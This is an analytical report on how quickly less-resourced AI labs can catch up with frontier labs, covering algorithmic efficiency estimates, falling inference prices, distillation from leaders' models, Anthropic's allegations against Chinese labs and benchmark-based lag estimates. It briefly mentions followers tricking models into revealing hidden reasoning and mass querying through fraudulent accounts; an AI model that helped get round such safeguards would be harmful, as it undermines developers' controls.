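Growth in training compute could explain why regressions show such steady algorithmic progress. The training compute of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and an old invention such as the Transformer became more valuable at larger scale, even without new inventions. A regression that estimates algorithmic progress from a time trend would count these gains as better algorithms.

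However, the extrapolation is very long. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP for Transformers and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, about five orders of magnitude short of the scale to which the results are extrapolated. The experiments also don't cover reinforcement learning or any innovation after 2023. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, twice the current figure.

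A cruder check on an older, smaller model gives a similarly slow rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which casts doubt on the exponential estimates altogether, cites nanochat, which matches GPT-2 at 1/600 of the cost. Over the roughly seven years since GPT-2, the cost fell 2.5-fold a year. If chips improved 1.4-fold a year, software accounts for only about 1.8-fold a year.

#### What this does to followers

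*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates how much scale can matter with an invented example involving "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The design has the same effect as multiplying compute by 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by four in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the benefit grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in scale, a follower training at 10²⁴ FLOP gets a multiplier of about 3.1. Its tenfold disadvantage in compute against a leader training at 10²⁵ FLOP then becomes a 13-fold disadvantage in effective compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, closing that gap takes 28 months instead of 25.

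A follower with fixed compute also misses the gains that come from scaling up old ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. Their advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. Today's followers already use Transformers, so they can't repeat the biggest gain in the historical record.

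Davidson thinks this effect hardly distorts the rates that leading labs calculate for themselves, because they probably compare one year's model with the next. In another invented example, a lab trains a 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. But at the lab's 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, the new methods match what the old ones do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of only 2.5-fold. The difference may be minor for Davidson's question of whether AI research could speed itself up without more hardware. It matters more with a two-year deadline, because a follower with fixed compute closes a tenfold gap in 23 months at 3.3-fold a year but needs 30 months at 2.5-fold.

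### How much is better data

Part of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better model recipes with the gains from better training data. They tested recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, including new optimizers and activation functions. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered for useful text by a trained classifier. Better data contributed more than better recipes, but Patel and Han say it would be naive to conclude that most AI progress from 2019 to 2024 was data engineering.

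Millidge (2025) had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data was important, but saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. The two are hard to separate. Reinforcement learning, for example, needed new algorithms, but it also needed models that could already solve some problems, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Better pretraining data helped produce those models.

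Data looks less important when judged by loss alone. A large comparison cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although it reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset. Loss is a poor way to compare datasets because it depends on the text used to measure it, and because data that targets particular skills can raise test scores much more than it improves general prediction.

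Progress through data probably helps followers more than progress that depends on scale. Anyone can download UltraFineWeb. The leaders' own data is private, but a well-funded lab can hire people to write and check training examples, as the leaders do. This is expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. An estimate that counts only FLOP leaves out this spending, so better data appears as a pure saving.

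### What falling prices measure

The price of using a given capability falls faster than the training compute needed to reach it, by most estimates. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question.

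The rate of decline depends on the benchmark. It is 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The headline figure in Roodman's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), is based on data since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites work showing that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. At the fast end, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* tracks unusual machine-learning tasks. GPT-4 cost about 60 cents on these tasks in 2023, and a later Llama model got the same score for about 0.14 cents.

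The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye find that it falls 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium before competitors offer the same performance. If so, the early fall in price partly reflects followers catching up, and using it to predict how fast they will catch up would be circular. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, adds that some of the decline may be subsidy, since investors cover AI companies' losses.

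Cheaper chips explain another part of the fall. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, which halves the cost of a fixed amount of computing every 21 months. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a fall of about 8.7-fold a year due to everything else.

Even this remainder doesn't measure how much training compute fell. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while the cost of running a model depends mainly on N. If the whole 8.7-fold fall came from smaller models, and labs cut the training data in proportion, training compute would have fallen by 8.7 × 8.7, or about 76-fold. If they instead trained the smaller models on 8.7 times as much data, it wouldn't have fallen at all.

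Labs train small models on a lot of data because, if enough people use a model, lower running costs make up for the extra cost of training. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that recent open-weight models used 20 times as much data per parameter as under the Chinchilla rule, and that the ratio had been growing 3.1-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that making a model ten times cheaper to run this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Distillation from a larger model also improves small models, but the usual accounts leave out the compute used for the larger model.

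*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, after adjusting for hardware, the algorithmic part of the price decline is close to the rate for pretraining. It treats the two rates as agreeing measures of the same progress, but warns that the price-based figure depends on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period. The agreement may be a coincidence, because a saving in training compute need not lower the cost of running a model by the same factor. If efficient training let a lab use a third of the compute, and it cut parameters and data equally, the model would be only 1.7 times smaller and so about 1.7 times cheaper to run.

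### Old frontier scores on a home computer

In August 2025, Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI measured how soon people could run frontier-level models at home. They looked for the best open-weight models that fit on one Nvidia RTX 5090, a top gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500. These models matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on four measures, including two academic tests and a site where people vote on answers. They cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* concludes that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage from a fixed level of capability.

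Running a model at home is much easier than training one. A model with 40 billion parameters can fit on a gaming graphics card, but training it on, say, 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, so a well-funded lab still has to do the training. For a Mythos-level model to run on a gaming computer in 2027, some lab would first have to match Mythos's ability, fit it into a small model and release the weights. The 6-to-12-month lag shows how quickly a capability can spread after that, at least for skills that small models can learn.

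### Which rate a follower can expect

The last column of the table below shows how long each quantity takes to fall tenfold. For the estimates of training compute, this is also how long after the leader a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute, and no way to get more, would reach the same capability.

| Measure | Fall per year | Months to halve | Months to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2012–2023 (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 2.7-fold | 8.4 | 28 |
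| Training compute, shared progress only (Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni) | 3.5-fold | 7 | 22 |
| Training compute, frontier scale (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*) | 2.1-fold | 11 | 37 |
| Training compute, very small scale (same paper) | about 1.35-fold | 28 | 92 |
| Training compute, record-setting models (MIRI) | 16- to 60-fold | 2–3 | 7–10 |
| All training, best guess (Epoch AI) | 10-fold (2 to 50) | 3.6 (2.1 to 12) | 12 (7 to 40) |
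| Price of a fixed score (Roodman and Bye) | 13-fold | 3.2 | 11 |
| Price of computing on AI chips (Epoch AI) | 1.49-fold | 21 | 69 |

Some of the estimates for training compute are below 24 months and others are above. The slower ones mostly leave out reinforcement learning, where much recent progress has happened, and the fastest come from the most efficient models rather than typical ones. A threefold to tenfold drop per year seems most plausible for a capable follower, though the evidence doesn't rule out twofold. None of the estimates is for hacking. The compute needed for a fixed level of exploit writing could fall faster than the compute needed for a broad test score if labs train specifically for exploit writing, or more slowly if exploit writing depends on abilities that appear only in very large models.

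The disagreement over efficiency matters much less for a follower that can expand its compute. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A follower whose compute grows only threefold a year closes a tenfold gap in 15 months if its efficiency grows only 2.1-fold a year, and in 20 months if it grows 1.35-fold. A hundredfold gap takes 30 or 40 months at those rates, so the follower misses the two-year deadline.

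These waits count only the compute in the final training run. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so a lab that could afford to train a Mythos-level model might still be unable to afford the experiments needed to learn how.

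## How much compute followers save by copying leaders

A follower can avoid some of that spending on experiments by learning from labs that have already run them. It can reconstruct a leader's methods from papers and hints, hire people who know them, or train its own model on text from the leader's model. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI asks whether such shortcuts can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. It judges them by whether they help followers more than leaders, because a gain that both share leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

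That test is right for parity but too strict for catch-up, where the target is fixed. If copying cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of s, it shortens the wait by ln s / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the follower's effective compute grows each year. For example, if efficiency triples every year and the follower's physical compute stays fixed, a threefold saving shortens the wait by one year.

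### Methods and the people who know them

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that a competitor can get close to a leader's results with only an outline of its method. A small academic team knew roughly what kind of network DeepMind had used, but not its exact architecture, loss functions or training tricks. Within seven months the team had built its own version, RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2 (1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP against 3 × 10²¹). On a measure of structural accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. The scores are close, but RoseTTAFold's shortfall from a perfect score was twice as large, so it would not count as a successful copy if the standard were equal accuracy.

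Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek's R1 came only 4.3 months after o1-preview. Epoch AI puts R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much. If general progress alone had closed that gap, a follower's effective compute would have had to grow about 600-fold a year. More plausibly, other labs learned from o1 what to try, which Epoch AI calls a "four-minute mile" effect. Epoch AI has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lags were probably longer. R1 may also be partly a product of distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using tricks to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models.

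Nobody seems to have estimated how much compute followers save by hiring researchers from leaders. Researchers move from leaders to followers, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but they also move the other way, and leaders pay more. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The closest measurement is from innovation economics, where a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that gossip and job changes can offset a tenfold disadvantage.

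Leaders can also use the methods that followers publish. DeepSeek's papers on more efficient attention and reinforcement learning are as open to OpenAI as to Moonshot, and Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Shared knowledge therefore does little to help followers catch up with leaders, though it still helps a follower reach a fixed level of capability once the follower has trained a model with it.

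### How distillation works

Distillation doesn't require the follower to know how the leader built its model. In the original, narrow sense of the word, a student model learns from all the probabilities that a teacher model assigns. For each token, the student's training minimises

−Σ p(v) ln q(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, p(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(v) is the student's. The student therefore learns something even from tokens that the teacher considered and didn't choose. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet don't provide these probabilities. An outside lab sees only the token that the teacher chose, v*, and minimises −ln q(v*), the ordinary pretraining loss. In principle the two agree when averaged over enough samples, so an outsider can make up for the missing probabilities by collecting more text.

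To distill a skill, a follower usually collects thousands of problems that require it, sends them to the leader's model and asks for worked solutions. It discards the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests, then uses supervised fine-tuning to train its own model to predict the remaining solutions token by token. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of chips because they can reuse one expensive query many times.

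Followers can also benefit from a leader's model without training their own to imitate its text. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that followers use American models to clean their training data and to grade their own models' attempts during reinforcement learning. Grading is valuable where success is hard to check. A simple program can verify a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly converted an entire codebase to another programming language takes a very capable grader.

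Followers most want the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a model's answer. Many American developers therefore hide it, so outsiders have to trick the model into outputting it.

### What the student learns and what it doesn't

The clearest numbers come from DeepSeek's own experiment with R1, in which the company fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. The table gives their scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students; MATH, a broader and easier set of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. Active parameters are those used to process each token.

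| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B model scores nearly as high as R1 on MATH but 24 points lower on AIME. The smaller models' GPQA results are worse than they look, because the questions have four options and guessing alone scores 25%. The 32B model's margin over chance is 80% of R1's, the 7B model's is about half, and the 1.5B model's is less than a fifth.

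The saving in compute depends just as much on the test. Epoch AI finds that an undistilled model would need several times as much pretraining compute to match the students on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude more on MATH. A follower that wants one narrow skill can therefore save a great deal. Exploit writing resembles MATH in that a machine can check the result, but it also requires wide knowledge of software, much as GPQA requires knowledge of science, so it is hard to say which saving applies. R1's students also had the advantage of learning from reasoning that was openly available, which a lab copying Claude or GPT could not get without deception.

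The savings look smaller for broad ability. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, and so with about a sixth of the training compute. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on its contribution. The figure also omits the compute used for the teacher model. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects, who worked on Olmo 3, says the project used millions of GPU hours on a government supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to generate synthetic data. A follower that queries a rival's model pays fees for this work instead of using its own scarce chips.

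OpenAI's "mini" models are rougher evidence. They plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports the same pattern in controlled training experiments.

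Another controlled experiment suggests that a student's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that called a model between 3 and 85 times on each problem, in a branching tree of attempts. More calls almost always improved the teacher, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear trend. It still fell short of the teacher after cleaner data, longer training and retraining all of its parameters, while a student with 4 billion parameters overtook the teacher. The experiment was very small in scale, but if the result holds for larger models, a follower will have to train a bigger model to match everything that a leader achieves with heavy computing at answer time.

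The same result shows that a student can beat its teacher. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 stated that models built through unauthorised distillation don't replicate the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found in pretraining experiments that weaker teachers can improve stronger students, and that strengthening the teacher further sometimes makes the student worse. In these cases, though, the follower needs a strong model of its own, which usually requires compute.

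Reinforcement learning is the hardest part to copy. The model has to learn from its own attempts, because another model's solutions contain steps it would never take and leave out the mistakes it makes. Lambert notes that generating these attempts uses most of the compute. A follower therefore still has to build practice environments and run the training on its own chips.

### The allegations against Chinese labs

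In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Anthropic wrote a letter on 10 June accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, and warned that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner.

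Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for the February campaigns. Applying that range to all four companies gives these volumes, which the last column compares with the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Multiple of the R1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.4–0.9 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 9–21 |
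| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130–325 billion | 33–81 |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | 72–180 |

CNAS exaggerates when it argues that even a third of the February total would exceed R1's fine-tuning data "by orders of magnitude". A third would be about 8 to 21 times CNAS's figure of 6.4 billion tokens for R1, and the three labs' actual shares were very unequal. Lambert expects DeepSeek's share to have had a negligible effect on its next model. But MiniMax could have filled a 200-billion-token fine-tuning set from Claude alone. Lambert thinks a set that size would be reasonable, and it would be ten times as large as Olmo 3's.

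Training on that much text takes little compute. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, one pass over 325 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 1% of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. The text could have given Moonshot and MiniMax a large head start in coding and in using software tools, the skills they targeted, but they would still have had to do the reinforcement learning that follows. Not every exchange yields a useful example, either. Lambert says researchers have often seen a particular teacher model's outputs make a student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

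All these counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs accused in February had responded publicly by the time of publication, and Alibaba didn't immediately reply to Reuters in June. When the US Commerce Department raised the issue in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Whether Chinese companies distilled American models is much less disputed than how much they gained from it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate in Toner (2026) that the evidence of such distillation was strong.

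### Whether copying closes the gap

Epoch AI thinks distillation probably narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. Inventing better methods doesn't favour followers, since leaders can run more experiments, and the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Reconstructing methods helps both leaders and followers. Only distillation clearly helps followers more than leaders, and Epoch AI has little confidence even in that conclusion.

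Distillation can determine whether a moderately rich lab meets a two-year deadline, even though it leaves that lab behind the frontier. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, no way to expand it, and efficiency that triples every year would need 25 months to match what the leader can do now. A threefold saving from distillation cuts that to 13 months, and Olmo 3's upper bound of sixfold cuts it to about six. If the gap is a hundredfold, the same savings cut the wait from 50 months to 38 or 31, which is still too long. If that follower also triples its compute each year, the wait is 25 months without distillation and 19 or 15 with it.

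These waits start only when the follower gets access. Once a model is on sale, the delay can be very short. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But because Mythos Preview is restricted and Fable 5 has safeguards, a follower could copy general coding skill more easily than exploit writing. There is also a risk of counting the saving twice, because the measured lags for Chinese models already include whatever those labs gained from distillation, as do some of the fastest estimates of efficiency growth.

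Sources disagree about how much followers have gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls it essential to the rise of Chinese models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

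*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the American company Zyphra, makes the most detailed case for the second view. It argues that copied solutions mostly help a model start solving a kind of problem, and that reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. A lab can get the same start without a teacher model by sampling many answers from its own model and training on the best ones. DeepSeek showed this in the original R1 paper, with a version that learned to reason from reinforcement learning alone, though less efficiently. The essay adds that American labs also copy, but from human experts they pay for training examples. Chinese labs could hire experts too, but querying a model is much cheaper. CNAS takes the small size of China's data industry as a sign that Chinese labs depend on distillation, but it may equally show that they haven't needed the industry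 yet.

Labs may also copy in ways that leave no trace in an American company's logs. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs* relays a story its author heard repeatedly in Beijing, that a leader pays a supplier about $10 million for expert-labelled data and gets one or two months of exclusivity, after which Chinese labs buy part of the same data for $1–2 million. People also told the author that Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were built on DeepSeek's open models. All this is hearsay, and the newsletter also cites public documents as counterevidence. Nvidia's description of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 mentions continued pretraining on about 15 trillion tokens. The tokens Moonshot allegedly took from Claude would be at most 0.6% of that. They were presumably far more useful than the average token, but with that much training of its own, Moonshot was doing more than copying.

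tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, try to separate the two contributions. Homegrown capability comes from domestic compute, talent and data. US-derived capability comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. They single out distillation because its influence may be large and it seems relatively fixable. The division is useful, but it's difficult to put numbers on it. A clean experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Benchmark scores can't settle it either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and coding tests and worse on abstract puzzles, which is what one would expect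 if they had copied the skills that are easiest to copy, and also if their developers had simply concentrated on skills that sell. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, wants a figure for the share of each foreign release that derives from American models, and admits that its own case is speculation without one.

The catch-up claim depends less on the share than on what would happen if followers lost access. In the formula, losing a threefold saving adds 12 months to the wait if the follower's compute is fixed and six if it triples every year. Even with the six to seven months by which GLM-5.3 trailed the closed frontier in hacking, the total is less than two years. Losing a sixfold saving adds about 20 months with fixed compute, which would bring the total to more than two years. A complete loss of access is unlikely, since Lambert thinks that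 blocking distillation through scattered accounts is close to impossible, but leaders are trying to prevent copying. Qi Ruifeng, a Chinese AI entrepreneur who credits much of China's earlier catch-up to real advances in efficiency, argues in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) ("Why are American models ahead again?") that American companies are now pushing followers to rely on their own models, data and training methods.

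Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that if the United States acted against both distillation and the loopholes in its chip controls, it might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic was arguing for those measures, so it had reason to present them as effective. Even with that lead, Chinese labs would reach each new capability within two years, though barely so at 24 months. Meta and xAI have far more compute than the Chinese labs and depend much less on copying to do the same.

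## How far behind followers are on benchmarks

Benchmark scores are more direct evidence of how far followers lag behind leaders than estimates based on efficiency and copying, which depend on uncertain inputs. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, and outsiders can compare the dates when leaders and followers first reached the same score. Recent estimates of the best follower's lag range from about one month to ten, depending mainly on which tests are used and what counts as a match.

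### From a score to a number of days

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. The testing company Artificial Analysis had launched this index in October to track capability over time on one continuous scale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares that score with the scores of closed models on public sale. The first closed model to reach 337 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days, or about three months, behind.

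The measured lag depends on the date used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Fable 5.1 on 4 November, when Moonshot published its weights. Its score didn't change after that, so the lag grew by a day every day. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already listed a score for the model on 27 October, and counting to that date gives a lag of 56 days. The earlier date is better for the catch-up claim because the claim is about when Moonshot had the capability, rather than when it released the weights.

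After a follower releases a model, the lag grows by one day each day until a better follower model comes out. Suppose the best open model improves every 100 days and each new one is 64 days behind at release. The lag then climbs from 64 days to 164, drops back to 64, and averages 114. An average over all days will therefore be longer than the lag at release, even when both are calculated from the same data.

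A follower's score seldom matches a leader's exactly, so the measured lag also depends on which leader the count starts from. Fable 5, which went on sale on 9 June, scored at least 323 but less than 337, so Kimi K3.1 Pro falls between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Raschka counts from the first closed model that scored at least as high as the follower, which gives a lag of 64 days at release. Counting from the last leader that scored lower could give as many as 148 days.

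Under either rule, the lag depends only on the order of the scores. Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December with 368, 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Artificial Analysis stretched the top of its scale so that the gap became 60 points, the lag would still be 93 days.

### One scale for different tests

Measuring progress over several years requires a scale that stays useful for longer than any single benchmark. Models soon score close to 100% on a benchmark, after which their scores no longer show which is more capable, and many pairs of models have never been tested on the same benchmark. The ECI solves both problems with a statistical model that Epoch AI researchers described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

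The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing students who had answered different exam questions. Each AI model has a single capability, c. Each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a slope, k, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(c − d)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores.

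Suppose model P scores 50% on an easy test, model Q scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has taken the other's test. A third model, R, has taken both, scoring 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If R's capability is set at 150 and both slopes at 0.1, the easy test must have a difficulty of 140, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.1 × 10)) is 73%, and the hard test a difficulty of 160. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty, so P's capability is 140 and Q's is 160. In practice Epoch AI also has to estimate the slopes, which requires many models with overlapping tests.

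Epoch AI sets the index's arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete half the time. By that rule, a leader eight points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long. Scores also shift when Epoch AI adds results and refits the index. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data, so scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

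The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) uses a simpler version of the method. It applies the formula to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and leaves out the slope, so the chance of success depends only on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, scored 800, against 999 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

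Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. Since October, the company has given knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. Equal weights make the index easy to understand, but different weights could change the ranking.

### The estimates side by side

Several other analyses use these indexes or similar tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) measured the lag of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, just after Moonshot announced it. A month earlier, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) averaged the lag over 18 sets of scores from Artificial Analysis. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long open models took to pass the first closed model of each new generation.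 The LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks split them into nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions the developers are not supposed to have seen. At every 5% step in score, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach that score.

| Date | Index or tests | Models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI | Open and closed (Epoch AI) | 3.5 months on average (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI reports as three |
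| 2023 to the end of 2025 | ECI | Chinese and US (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | ECI | Open and closed (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average, or 6 with a stricter rule |
| April 2026 | 16 benchmarks | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models (CAISI) | about 8 months |
| 2026 | 9 public benchmarks | Open and closed (LessWrong analysis) | 4 to 6 months |
| 2026 | 8 private benchmarks | Open and closed (LessWrong analysis) | 8 to 10 months |
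| June 2026 | 18 Artificial Analysis scores | Open and closed (Dborin) | just under 5 months on average |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 and US models (scaling01) | 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 by trend line |
| July 2026 | ECI | Kimi K3 and US models (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 by trend line |
| August 2026 | 4 tests of AI agents | Open models and Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 (Cloutier and colleagues) | 4.8 or 6 months |
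| 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models (Raschka) | 93 days |
| 3 December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Amazon Ergo and closed models (Raschka) | 177 days |

All of these lags are well under 24 months. The longest is the 14 months between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and a Chinese model matching it in May 2024. Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models four months behind in a September 2026 report, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware.

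### What counts as a match

Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for early 2026 is four months, but it would be six if a follower had to score higher than a leader to count as having caught up. Epoch AI instead refits the index many times on random samples of the benchmark scores and counts a follower as level with a closed model if the follower comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits.

Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The strict rule measures the lag from Gemini 3 Pro's release. If the scores are uncertain enough, the looser rule treats the two models as equal and measures from the next closed model that was clearly better, which gives a shorter lag.

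The looser rule reduces the risk of mistaking noise for a real difference, but it counts every doubtful case in the follower's favour. Six months seems a fairer central estimate. The average gap of eight points supports this, since it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

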